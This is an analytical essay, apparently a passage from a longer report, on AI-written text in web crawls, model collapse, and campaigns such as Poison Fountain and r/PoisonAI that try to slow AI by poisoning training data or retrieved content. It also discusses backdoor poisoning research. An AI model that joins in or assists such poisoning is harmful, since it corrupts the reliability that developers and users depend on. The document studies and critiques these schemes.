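On English-only pages, the raw count is too high when AI text makes up less than about 14% of pages and too low when it makes up more. The count also understates growth, because a 40-point rise, from 10% to 50%, would appear as a 27-point rise. On bilingual pages, the detector would flag more than a quarter of pages as AI text even if none contained any.

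Rearranging the formula gives a correction:

AI share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages as AI-generated before ChatGPT and 10% in July 2026. If that 1% is the false-positive rate and the detector caught 72.5% of AI pages, the real share in July 2026 was (10 − 1) ÷ (72.5 − 1), or about 13%. Visokay and colleagues criticise Pew for reporting uncorrected figures, but this correction barely reduces the gap between Pew's figure and their own 33% for English-only pages. To explain the whole gap, Pew's detector would have to miss more than 70% of AI pages.

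Some of the difference probably comes from the choice of pages. The 500-character minimum excluded 42% of the pages Common Crawl had captured. If none of the excluded pages contained AI text, the 33% share among longer pages would fall to 19% of all captured pages. Pew also used a different cut-off for flagging a page. Visokay and colleagues' correction may leave in some false positives, since it still gives AI shares of 0.8% to 4.9% for 2019, depending on the group of sites. The safest estimate seems to be that between 13% and 33% of English pages contain AI text.

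The estimate for other languages is less reliable. Open Pangram caught only 36% of AI text in the non-English tests, which covered a few languages and used models from around 2023. If it catches twice as much on the web, the true share could be roughly half the estimate. Graphite's detectors caught more than 98% of AI articles on average, but that test used only unedited articles that three models wrote from short summaries.

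### From web pages to training tokens

Developers filter crawled pages before training on them, so the AI share of the training data can differ from the AI share of the crawl. Suppose a crawl has 240 AI-written pages and 760 human-written pages, all of the same length. A filter that keeps 5% of the AI pages and 10% of the human pages leaves 12 and 76, so the AI share falls from 24% to 14%. If the filter instead keeps 20% of the AI pages, because they are tidy and grammatical, it leaves 48 and the AI share rises to 39%. The AI share of tokens also depends on page length. If the AI pages were twice as long as the human ones, they would supply 24% of the tokens that pass the first filter.

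Combining the newest web crawl with older ones lowers the overall share of AI text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a public dataset of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. If a developer took a tenth of its web text from a crawl with 24% AI text and the rest from crawls with 1%, AI text would make up 3.3% of the total. Adding books, code or synthetic data would change the share in the full training set.

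Filtering has not kept out all AI text. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, ran a detector on two filtered collections, NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC and an educational selection from FineWeb. In both, the estimated probability of AI text was flat until ChatGPT's release and then rose sharply. Thomas and colleagues excluded the pages that NVIDIA had deliberately rephrased, so the increase was in the supposedly original text.

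### Models trained on different years of the web

In 2024, the Hugging Face team that built FineWeb looked for damage from AI text by training identical models on web crawls from different years. The models had 1.8 billion parameters, and the team used 27 billion tokens from each snapshot. Words that chatbots overuse, such as "delve", became much more common in crawls from 2023 onwards, yet models trained on the newest crawls were among the best on standard tests. The team concluded only that AI text did not seem to do drastic harm at that scale. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about a tenth of English pages contained AI text at the time, so the experiment is weak evidence about today's crawls.

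Thomas and colleagues trained a model with 411 million parameters on each year of three web collections, the longest of which runs from 2013 to 2025. They then measured

excess loss = loss on year t after training on year s − loss on year t after training on year t

The excess was smallest for neighbouring years, and larger when a model trained on older text predicted newer text than the other way round. These results help in choosing a model for future work, but they don't test for collapse. If half of a crawl were AI-written, a model trained on it would do well on test text from the same crawl, which would be full of the same phrases. Subtracting that model's loss also removes any difference in quality between years, which a test for collapse would need to measure.

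Someone could easily blame AI for older changes in their data. Web documents have been getting longer and more compressible since 2013, which may be a sign of repetition, although longer documents also tend to compress better. The mix of subjects changed abruptly in 2017, when Common Crawl widened its coverage. Someone comparing the web of 2025 with that of 2015 would probably find more repetitive text even if chatbots had never been released.

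This is a problem for methods that look for contamination by comparing new text with old. SynthSentry, the tool from Myakala and colleagues, scores a whole collection instead of individual pages. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about the text's predictability. They usually disagree less about generated text. With a single measurement, the score would be the number of standard deviations from the average for clean human text. With three, it is

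score = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

Here f contains the three measurements, μ contains their averages in clean text, and Σ is their covariance matrix. Including Σ avoids counting overlapping signs of contamination twice.

In small tests, the score ranked collections by contamination, even when the text came from a family of generators left out of the development data. Setting the threshold was harder. A simple method produced four times as many false alarms as intended, and Myakala and colleagues had to recalibrate it for each kind of text because legal documents and computer code are naturally repetitive. The clean reference text must also predate widespread AI writing, so it gets older every year. The drift that Thomas and colleagues measured could therefore be mistaken for contamination.

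### Why deployed models sound alike

Users can see a lack of variety by asking several chatbots the same open question. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 such questions from real conversations and studied more than 70 language models. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, with 50 answers from each, nearly all the answers compared time to a river or, less often, a weaver. Individual models also repeated themselves, even with settings meant to encourage variety, and different companies' models often used similar phrases.

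This lack of variety looks like late-stage collapse, but recursive training is only one possible cause, and probably not the main one. Preference training can produce the same effect in a single round by favouring some kinds of answer over others. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared models after ordinary fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The feedback-trained models gave much less varied answers. Both versions had the same pretraining, so AI text on the web cannot explain the difference.

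Other evidence suggests that the models still contain the variety. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Jiayi Zhang, Simon Yu and colleagues asked chatbots for several answers at once, with a probability for each, instead of just one. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse without retraining. Rephrasing an order would not bring back iced rooibos in a café model that had lost it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues attribute much of the sameness to human raters, who tend to prefer familiar-sounding text.

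Preference training does not fully explain why rival companies' models resemble one another. The models learn from much the same web pages and often from the same public datasets, and raters at different companies may have similar tastes. Some developers also train on the output of other companies' models, a form of recursive training. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and synthetic text as possible causes, but could not separate their effects without access to the companies' training data. It would help to compare otherwise similar models that have not had preference training, some trained on text from before 2022 and others on text from after 2022. If the output of the second group were less varied, AI text on the web would be a more likely cause.

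### The capability record

Meanwhile, models have kept improving at the tasks that benchmarks measure. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index, on which GPT-5 scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of web pages with AI text rose from roughly 9% to 24% over the same two years.

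This is strong evidence against a general collapse that users would notice. If new models were broadly worse at predicting text and solving problems, developers could hardly have kept raising the best score at this rate. The index tracks the best score so far, so it cannot fall, but a collapse would make it plateau, and it has not plateaued.

The index does not measure how fast models would have improved with cleaner data. Developers used more computing power and better methods over the same period, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks raised scores in maths and programming without relying on new web text. If models would have gained 16 points a year with clean data, AI text would already be slowing progress by an eighth, and the published scores would be the same.

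Losses in the tails of the distribution could also go unnoticed, because average scores can rise anyway, as they did in Microsoft's trials while trivia scores fell. The index is especially unlikely to show losses in the languages where Thompson and colleagues found the most machine translation, because few benchmarks use those languages.

Training data also lags behind the web. If a model's training data was collected up to January 2025, its newest text came from a web where about 11% of pages contained AI text, and most of its older data contained far less. The evidence so far therefore comes largely from models trained on less AI text than future models will be, if developers sample new crawls in the same way.

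## Proposals to slow AI by degrading its training data

Some campaigners want training data to get worse much faster than it would on its own. They believe that advanced AI could destroy humanity, that governments will not stop it in time, and that bad data could at least slow its development. Most of their plans rely on data poisoning, although people often discuss these plans as if they relied on model collapse.

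### The "Mess AI" proposal

The most explicit argument comes from a forum post whose author calls the idea "Mess AI". Writing after Anthropic published a study of data poisoning in October 2025, the author assumes that the campaign to pause AI is failing because a pause requires perfect coordination. The author argues that corrupting training data requires no coordination, because any group can do it alone and groups that disagree about everything else would still add to the same damage.

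The author also claims that this already happens on a large scale, but the evidence is thin. It consists of three social media posts: a joke about AI factions sabotaging one another, a plan to mislead competitors' models, and Anthropic's announcement of its study. None of them describes an ongoing campaign.

"Mess AI" also argues that bad data would mainly harm the most dangerous systems. People who ask a chatbot a question would seldom run into a corrupted fact, but an agent working unsupervised through millions of steps would eventually run into one. Corrupting the data might therefore prevent autonomous superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) while leaving everyday tools mostly usable.

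A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose an agent has the same small chance, ε, of making a fatal mistake at every step. The longest task that it completes half the time is then about

0.693/ε steps

Now suppose that corrupted data adds one fatal mistake per million steps.

| Fatal mistakes without corrupted data | Longest task, clean data | Longest task, corrupted data |
|---|---|---|
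| 1 in 1,000 steps | 693 steps | 692 steps |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 693,000 | 347,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 6.9 million | 630,000 |

The most reliable system loses 91% of its range, while the least reliable loses almost nothing. Until developers deal with the corrupted data, no other improvement can get the agent in this example past 693,000 steps. The calculation assumes that the agent never notices and repairs its own mistakes, which is a strong assumption for a system capable enough to be dangerous.

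The author concedes several drawbacks. Developers could filter their data or use only old text, though this would limit how much data they have. AI systems not based on language models would be less affected. Corrupted data could also make it harder to build AI that shares human goals, or to trust that anyone had succeeded. It could even raise the risk of a future with vast amounts of suffering, because it would make the record of what people want less clear.

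The author also acknowledges the unilateralist's curse, which arises when any one of many groups can act without the others' consent. If 20 groups consider a harmful plan and each has a 10% chance of mistakenly judging it good, there is an 88% chance that at least one goes ahead. The proposal's main attraction is that a group can act alone, but this also makes the plan impossible to call off. The author concludes that Mess AI is not a very good idea, but that nobody has a better one.

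### Is a pause failing?

The premise looked stronger in 2025 than it does now. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that weekly volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI, a confederation of campaign groups in 17 countries, doubled to about 100 after OpenAI's agents broke into the website Hugging Face in July 2026. Sign-ups reached 681 in the week when an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* describes bills in Britain and the United States that would ban superintelligence, but finds little sign that governments are preparing to act together.

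In November 2026, Elliot Callender went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices to demand that the company lobby for a treaty and stop using AI to improve AI. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* gives companies' usual reply to requests that they stop alone, that if one laboratory or country stops, another will carry on. The article is also sceptical of treaties, because training is hard to see from outside a data centre.

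Mess AI is meant to avoid that reply, since bad data on the open web is available to every developer that collects it. But the comparison with a pause is a little unfair, because it requires a pause to be perfect and Mess AI only to do some good. A pause that bound only the leading developers would also be imperfect, but it might still delay AI progress more than a slightly worse dataset would.

Most campaigners have not tried to degrade training data. Pull The Plug, a British group that favours direct action, interrupts industry dinners and conferences instead, and other AI campaigns reject direct action altogether. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, sees a gap between how urgent the danger seems to safety advocates and how open they are to drastic measures.

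### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, tries to put a similar idea into practice. According to a Futurism article that followed a report in The Register, the project supplies computer code containing logic errors and asks website owners to help AI companies' crawlers (the programs that collect web pages) pick it up. The organisers hope that models trained on the code will become less reliable.

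Nobody has publicly confirmed who runs the project. Red Hot Cyber reports that five people are involved, some of whom work for major companies, based on The Register's account, which relied on an anonymous source. According to 24sata's *‘Otrovat ćemo vam modele’*, the source claims to work at one of the large American technology companies involved in the AI boom and wants to show that AI has an Achilles heel.

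The organisers say they are acting because they agree with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that machine intelligence threatens the human species. They write that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The source told The Register that only weapons are left, because regulation cannot stop a technology that has already spread around the world.

SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* traces the idea to research on how little malicious data an attack needs. Mess AI also cites this study, by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers found that 250 carefully made documents could compromise a model's output, as Hackaday's *It Only Takes A Handful Of Samples To Poison Any Size LLM* (2025) reports. The number did not grow with the size of the model, although the largest they tested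 had only 13 billion parameters.

The study supports both proposals less than it appears to. The researchers planted a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when it sees a particular trigger, but Poison Fountain's organisers want a model that writes worse code for everyone. A backdoor needs only one unusual association, which nothing else in the training data contradicts, whereas faulty code has to compete with a great deal of working code. One commenter in atomic128's *Poison Fountain*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, made a similar objection, asking how constantly changing faulty code could achieve any specific, measurable aim.

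The campaign's forum lists a goal of serving one terabyte of bad data a day by the end of 2026. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 250 billion tokens a day, so 60 days' output would match the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3. But the amount served only measures what crawlers downloaded, and a developer may have discarded all of it.

Evidence that poisoning has had an effect is much harder to find. According to Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?* ("How does AI poisoning work?"), most large AI companies rarely comment on poisoning. OpenAI has acknowledged that its crawlers encounter such attempts, but this does not show whether any of them worked.

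### Protests with other aims

Artists and website owners use some of the same techniques for a different purpose. GZERO Media's *Warning* describes Nightshade, a program that alters images to interfere with AI training, as a defence for copyright holders. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* places Nightshade in the same movement as people who flood the web with AI text and people who upload corrupted information, though their aims differ.

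Website owners also use tarpits, which lead unwanted crawlers into an endless series of worthless pages. Rambler reports that the internet company Cloudflare sells a version called AI Labyrinth, and that its users include the Associated Press and the publisher Condé Nast. Owners have a practical reason to use tarpits, because crawlers can use more of a server's resources than ordinary visitors do. LWN distinguishes good crawlers from bad ones mainly by their respect for those resources, and cites Common Crawl, which collects pages once for many users to share, as a good example.

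A developer can satisfy artists who use Nightshade by leaving their pictures alone or paying for them, and tarpit owners by staying off their sites. Poison Fountain works only if the developer collects the data and trains on it, and no licence fee would satisfy its organisers. One commenter in atomic128's discussion took the project for a kind of copy protection that gives good data to companies that pay and bad data to those that steal. Another replied that the project's website does not read like that at all.

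Moral arguments for poisoning mostly concern consent. Thomson calls poisoning an innovative response to an intrusion on the moral rights of artists and users, and compares it with make-up designed to defeat facial recognition. Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI is data poisoning a new form* (2026) places it in the tradition of civil disobedience, alongside the Alabama bus boycott and farm workers who broke machinery. That comparison fits a campaign to damage the technology itself less well than it fits protesters whose demands could be met.

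r/PoisonAI, a Reddit forum separate from the Poison Fountain forum, began in January 2026. Its founder told Exame's *Ele criou um fórum no Reddit para sabotar o negócio bilionário* (2026) that hatred of generative AI was the only motive. Exame reported that the forum had 34,000 users in mid-August, and a few days later AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported 46,000 followers. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the forum because the posts were clearly satire.

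The forum's best-known success came in June 2026, when DuckDuckGo's AI assistant told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies, a story that members had invented. The assistant had looked up their posts and summarised them, so training was not involved. Teddy Ferdinand, a security specialist quoted by Exame, points out that the model may have been working correctly with manipulated information. DuckDuckGo could correct the answer without retraining the model, so the incident is not evidence that the forum made a model less capable.

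### Four ideas about bad data

People who hope that bad or scarce data will slow AI may mean any of four things, only two of which are mainly about model collapse.

| Idea | Mechanism | What the effect depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Add ordinary machine-written text to the web | Model collapse | The share of synthetic text in training data |
| Spread false or faulty data | Data poisoning | What the data teaches, and how much of it survives filtering |
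| Withhold human data | Scarcity, with collapse as a possible consequence | How much is withheld, and whether copies exist elsewhere |
| Wait for self-improving AI to degrade | Model collapse | How much outside information reaches the system |

As people publish more ordinary chatbot text, developers collect it with everything else, and new models learn less about rare words, facts and skills. Extra data then brings smaller gains, so developers get less for the money they spend on larger models. Fact-checking does not solve the problem, because each page may be accurate. In the theory of strong model collapse, doubling the synthetic share of the training data quadruples the permanent squared error.

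A small group of volunteer campaigners could hardly add enough AI text to the web to make a difference. If 24% of web pages contained AI text, doubling that share to 48% would require about 46 new pages of AI text for every 100 pages that already exist. Businesses and ordinary users might add that many over several years without meaning to.

**False or faulty data** could slow AI development by teaching models errors. For example, a model might learn subtle programming errors that its agents then repeat during long tasks. Developers who use those agents for their own research would have to check more of the work by hand, so the next model would take longer to build. This does not depend on model collapse, because it could happen after a single round of training on errors written by people.

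Supporters can also argue that a poisoning attempt helps their cause even if it fails. One commenter in atomic128's discussion expected it to make data selection more expensive. Another remarked that a rat that rejected every poison would surely starve, apparently meaning that a filter strict enough to catch all poisoned data would also reject too much good data. If a developer tightens its filters and wrongly discards 10% of human pages, it loses that material whether or not the tighter filters were needed, and unusual pages are probably the most likely to be discarded.

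**Withholding human data.** Writers and publishers can refuse permission, put their work behind a paywall or sue. Futurism notes that copyright cases threaten to seriously restrict how companies collect data. Developers would have less human text to train on and would have to pay for it, use older text or generate more synthetic text. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that companies are running out of natural sources and prioritize human writing over synthetic data.

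Withholding human text also raises the synthetic share of what remains. If 76 of 100 pages are human and the owners of half of those refuse access, the AI share rises from 24% to 39% without any new AI pages. Losing even a small amount of data can do more harm if the material is rare. If the ten customers who ordered the café's rare drinks had kept their receipts, the café would have lost only 1% of its data, but all of its information about those drinks.

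**Waiting for self-improving AI to degrade.** The forecast is that, without any campaign to degrade training data, progress will slow just when an intelligence explosion should have begun, because AI systems will write more and more of their successors' data and new human data will make up a shrinking share. Zenil's theorem is the formal version of this argument.

The theorem does not cover systems that keep learning from outside tests, and Tom's Hardware describes recursive self-improvement as a cycle of testing, feedback and improvement. The forecast is therefore more plausible for subjects where answers are hard to check, such as history, than for code. Anyone who wants to slow AI through model collapse would also be relying on a failure that every developer is trying to prevent.

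### The value of a temporary delay

These ideas don't have to stop AI permanently to be useful to campaigners. In atomic128's discussion, a commenter called bmacho argued that every period in which AI is worse gives people that much more time for "a real action". On this view, developers may well clean up their data eventually, but the delay will have worked if governments agree on limits first.

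Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that governments agree on effective limits, and that a dangerous system is three years away. The chance that the limits come in time is about 27%, or 31% if degraded training data delays the system by six months. If the alternative is human extinction, four percentage points would be a large benefit, so someone who accepts that premise might support a plan that will probably achieve little.

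The example assumes that the delay applies to the dangerous system. If developers lose six months on one model and make up the time on the next, campaigners gain nothing. The example also assumes that governments work just as hard on regulation when AI is improving more slowly. PauseAI's membership surge came after alarming demonstrations of what AI agents could do. If less capable models made the danger seem less urgent, and the yearly chance of agreement fell from 10% to 8%, the chance of getting limits in time would be about 25%, lower than without the delay.

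## Would degraded data slow capability growth?

Campaigners who hope to slow AI progress with bad data need five conditions to hold at once. The bad data has to get past developers' filters, and it has to replace good data rather than add to it. Its effects have to survive later training, in which software or people check the model's answers. Progress has to depend on web text, and substitutes for web text have to be too expensive. If each condition independently had a 70% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be about 17%.

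That calculation treats every condition as either met or unmet, but most are met to some degree. A filter that removes nearly all the bad data still costs money to run and throws away some good pages. The defences described below therefore slow developers down a little even when they work.

### Getting past the filters

Ordinary chatbot text gets through data filters. Thomas and colleagues found more of it in Nemotron-CC and FineWeb after ChatGPT's release, although both datasets are filtered. Fluent pages with false claims probably get through too, since most filters score pages on how they are written.

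Crude junk is less likely to get into training data, because developers already reject most of what they crawl. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) cites an experiment in which keeping about 10% of a raw crawl gave the best results.

Suppose a crawl contains 100 good pages and campaigners add 100 bad ones. A filter that removes 90% of the bad pages and 5% of the good ones leaves 95 good pages and 10 bad ones, so nearly a tenth of the remaining pages are bad.

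Screening also takes computing power. Myakala and colleagues measured how much their tool, SynthSentry, needs on a single processor core. Calculating two simple word statistics took about one to three core-hours per billion tokens, but running the text through three small language models took roughly 3,700 to 7,000. For 15 trillion tokens, that is 55 million to 106 million core-hours, or about $2 million to $3 million at an assumed price of 3 cents per core-hour. This is an upper bound, since they used no graphics processors and handled one document at a time. Using the language models only on borderline cases cut the cost by 62%. A large developer could easily afford this, but Myakala and colleagues assume that nobody is trying to evade the tool.

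The same team tested what happens when a filter removes too much. They put documents containing eight invented facts into a small collection, made 70% of the collection synthetic, and removed the most suspicious parts first. A small model's recall of the facts did not change when they removed 60% of the collection. When they removed 75%, the filter began discarding the documents that contained the facts, and recall fell from 100% to 75% with one kind of synthetic text and from 88% to 63% with another.

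### Displacing good data

Campaigners can add pages to the web, but they can't delete anyone else's. Poison Fountain's goal of one terabyte a day would come to about 91 trillion tokens a year, which is a lot even compared with the 180 trillion to 500 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues estimate people uploaded to the internet in 2024. But even if the campaign met that goal, people would still write and upload their own text.

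If a developer has more good text than it can use, bad data wastes only computing power. When 10% of the training tokens are useless, the developer needs 11% more training to get through the same amount of good text. Bad data displaces good data only when the developer can't afford that extra training or has no more good text to add.

Ordinary chatbot use may displace far more human writing than any campaign. A shop owner who would once have described her own products publishes a chatbot's description instead. Someone else asks a chatbot a question they would once have posted on a public forum, so people never write the answers. Filtering synthetic text out of training data does not replace this missing human writing.

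### Surviving later training

A model that has learned programming or arithmetic errors from the web can unlearn them during reinforcement learning, provided the tests expose them. Bad data is most likely to leave lasting errors in material that is hard to check, such as the dates in a biography, because later training hardly covers it.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., October 2025) showed that a small, nearly constant number of documents can implant a backdoor, a narrow behaviour set off by a trigger, in models of different sizes. Mess AI and Poison Fountain both draw on this study, but it does not establish a general loss of ability. The models behaved normally without the trigger, which the researchers treated as one of the attacker's aims.

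Models gain general ability from very many examples, and a fixed number of bad ones makes up a smaller share of the data as datasets grow. If a dataset grows tenfold with no more bad documents, the permanent squared error in the theory of strong model collapse falls by a factor of 100. A campaign to reduce models' general ability would therefore have to grow as fast as the datasets to keep the same effect.

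### How much human text is left

The proposal looks stronger if developers are running out of text, because a developer with no spare text can't replace what it loses. Villalobos and colleagues, most of whom work at Epoch AI, estimated how much text exists.

| Source | Trillion tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 |
| Web pages that search engines index | 510 | 130 to 2,100 |
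| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 |

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that only 10% to 40% of web text is worth training on after duplicates are removed. But a model can learn from the same text several times, which they treat as multiplying the stock by three to five. For example, a fifth of 510 trillion tokens, used three times, is equivalent to 306 trillion. They put the effective stock at around 300 trillion tokens in their summary.

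Training sets had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. If that continued, the largest would use the whole stock of text between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median estimate. Developers often train small models on far more text than models of that size need, because small models are cheaper to run. If the leading developers did this, they would reach the limit about a year sooner.

OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* quotes Elon Musk's claim that AI companies have exhausted all human data and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's view that the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined disagrees, pointing out that almost all recent models learned from the public web, which leaves a great deal of other data.

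The training sets that developers have disclosed since then fall well short of the projection. Growth of 2.4 times a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024 would have meant training sets of about 86 trillion tokens in 2026. The K2-Horizon models' corpus has 22 trillion, and almost half of the tokens used in training are synthetic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may use much more, but they don't publish the figures.

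For a developer that depends on Common Crawl, the shortage is probably real. Between 10% and 40% of 130 trillion tokens is 13 trillion to 52 trillion, a range that includes the size of the K2-Horizon corpus. The shortage would help explain why developers have generated trillions of tokens of synthetic text. But models kept improving over the same two years, so the supply of web text was probably not the main limit on their progress.

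### What developers can use instead

Crawls from before November 2022 contain almost no chatbot text, and campaigners can't alter the copies that developers already hold or add backdated pages to them. But a model trained only on old crawls would know nothing about recent events or new programming tools, so its developer would also need some current text from a source it trusted.

Developers can also reuse clean text. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which repeating data and adding more computer code made up for losing up to 75% of the text. But each repetition helps less than the one before, and a developer that already repeats its best pages has less to gain.

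Private text is plentiful but hard to get. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and similar platforms hold about a quadrillion tokens (a thousand trillion), and messaging apps about as many again. Using all of it would postpone a shortage by about a year and a half. It would also gravely violate users' privacy and probably lead to lawsuits, and the data is divided among rival companies. Licensing a newspaper archive or a publisher's books costs money but avoids most of these problems, and the seller knows who wrote the text.

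Developers could pay people to write more. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. This is hopeless as a replacement for the web. It would be more realistic to pay a few thousand specialists to write about subjects that the remaining web text covers badly.

Chatbot conversations are another source of new data, which grows with the number of users. A user who pastes in an error message, or complains that an answer is out of date, gives the developer information that may not be anywhere on the web. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in 2024, though that figure excludes what users wrote. Privacy limits how much of this data a developer can use, and people can lie to a chatbot as easily as on a web page.

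### Marks on AI-generated text

If AI-written text carried a reliable mark, developers could remove it before training while rarely removing human writing by mistake. European Union law now requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable, according to the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026). The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December 2026. Dagens PS's *2 december* (2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot among the older systems. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

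Text is usually marked with a statistical watermark. As Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026) explains, the program often has several equally suitable words available, and it uses a secret key to favour some slightly. A detector with the key can recognise the pattern, which readers don't notice. The pattern disappears if someone rewrites the text a little, translates it into another language and back, or runs it through an open model on their own computer.

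The duty also has large gaps from the point of view of someone assembling training data.

| Text that a crawler might collect | Does it carry a mark? |
|---|---|
| A long chatbot answer, copied without changes | It should, if the system is subject to the duty |
| The same answer after rewriting | Probably not any more |
| A chatbot text of under 200 tokens | The voluntary code of practice does not call for a watermark |
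| AI-written source code | No duty |
| An AI translation of a human page | No duty |
| Anything generated before 2 August 2026 | No duty |
| A false page written by a person | No duty |

The European Commission exempts source code from marking in its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). It reasons that the marks exist to protect people from deception, so text meant for machines does not need them. This exemption matters for Poison Fountain, whose material is faulty code. The final version of the guidelines also exempts translations, according to the law firm Reed Smith. That is unfortunate for speakers of less common languages, because much of the web in those languages is already machine-translated.

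Developers may also struggle to check for marks in bulk, because each provider's watermark needs the right detection tool until common standards exist. Hamit (2026), in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*, reports that about 190 companies and organisations had signed the voluntary code by the end of July, and that Google is a signatory. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, according to Media News' *Od 2 grudnia starsze generatory AI też muszą znakować treści* (2026).

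Marks on chatbot text should help most against its accidental build-up. They offer almost no protection against people who deliberately write false pages, because those people have no reason to mark them.

### From lost text to lost time

A scaling law gives a rough idea of what lost text costs. The best-known one comes from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which trained more than 400 language models:

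test loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

This is the earlier curve for training data with a term added for N, the number of parameters. E is the constant, D is the number of training tokens, and B/D^β is the data term. The Chinchilla study reported a β of 0.28. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to 240 of the study's results, read off a published chart, and found a β of 0.37. It traced the difference to the original fitting program, which had stopped too early.

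If new web text makes up 20% of a corpus and half of that text becomes useless, the usable data falls by 10%. This multiplies the data term by 0.9^(−β), raising it by 3% to 4%. If half the whole corpus became useless, the data term would rise by 21% to 29%.

The total loss would change much less. For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the data term is 2% to 4% of the total under the two sets of constants. These calculations use the unrounded exponents, because Besiroglu and colleagues found that rounding 0.2849 to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. A small change in total loss can still matter, since developers pay a great deal for small improvements.

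To turn lost text into lost time, assume that training sets keep growing by a factor of 2.4 a year and that progress depends only on the amount of usable text. Assume also that nothing replaces the lost text and that the useless text does no harm beyond being useless. The delay in years is then

log₁₀(old amount ÷ new amount) ÷ 0.38

where 0.38 is the base-10 logarithm of 2.4. For a 10% loss, this gives 0.046 ÷ 0.38, or 0.12 years.

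If good text is plentiful and the developer can train for longer, the delay is about half as long. Under the Chinchilla study's rule for using computing power efficiently, 2.4 times as much data goes with about 5.8 times as much computing power. The 11% of extra training in the earlier example would then equal about three weeks' growth in computing power.

| Text that becomes useless | Rise in the data term | Rise in total test loss | Delay if nothing replaces the text | Delay if the developer trains for longer |
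|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% to 4% | 0.07% to 0.12% | 6 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 20% | 6% to 9% | 0.14% to 0.26% | 3 months | 7 weeks |
| 50% | 21% to 29% | 0.5% to 0.9% | 9½ months | 5 months |

With Villalobos and colleagues' range for the growth rate, the six weeks could be five to nine weeks, and the nine and a half months could be seven and a half to thirteen months.

The 20% row also shows that a developer in this example could lose at most about three months by giving up new web text altogether. By the same formula, a developer whose filter wrongly discards 5% of good text would lose about three weeks. Neither figure includes the effect of losing the most recent or most unusual pages.

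These delays don't add up from one model to the next. If half of all new text stays useless, every later model arrives the same six weeks late. The delay would grow only if the useless share of the corpus grew.

The exponent does not affect the delay. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports fitted exponents of about 0.52 for RedPajama, a largely web-based collection, and 0.87 for Cosmopedia, a synthetic one. At 0.87, losing half the text would raise the data term by 83%, but new text would also reduce the term faster, so the developer would need the same time to recover.

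A developer could also make up for the loss with a bigger model. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the model in this example would have to be 8% larger to offset losing a tenth of its text, and nearly twice as large to offset losing half. Training it would cost about the same, since there would be fewer tokens, but each use would cost more. Under the original constants, the model would have to be 15% larger to offset losing a tenth, and more than three times as large to offset losing half. Both sets of constants come from models with at most about 16 billion parameters, so they may be quite inaccurate for a model this large.

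The assumption most likely to be wrong is that progress depends only on the amount of text. If it did, the increase from 15 trillion tokens in 2024 to 22 trillion in 2026 would be worth about five months of progress, but models improved by much more than that in those two years. Much of the improvement evidently came from other sources, such as reinforcement learning, and bad web text does little to slow progress from those sources. The delays in the table are therefore probably too long, at least for skills that benchmarks measure.

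### What the averages leave out

Supporters of the proposal reasonably reply that average loss is the wrong measure. In the example, a tenth of the corpus became useless, but all of that tenth was new text, so half of the material on recent events is gone. Old crawls and repeated data can't replace it. Web search helps the model less than it might because it can return the same bad pages, as happened with DuckDuckGo's answer about Donald Trump and rabies.

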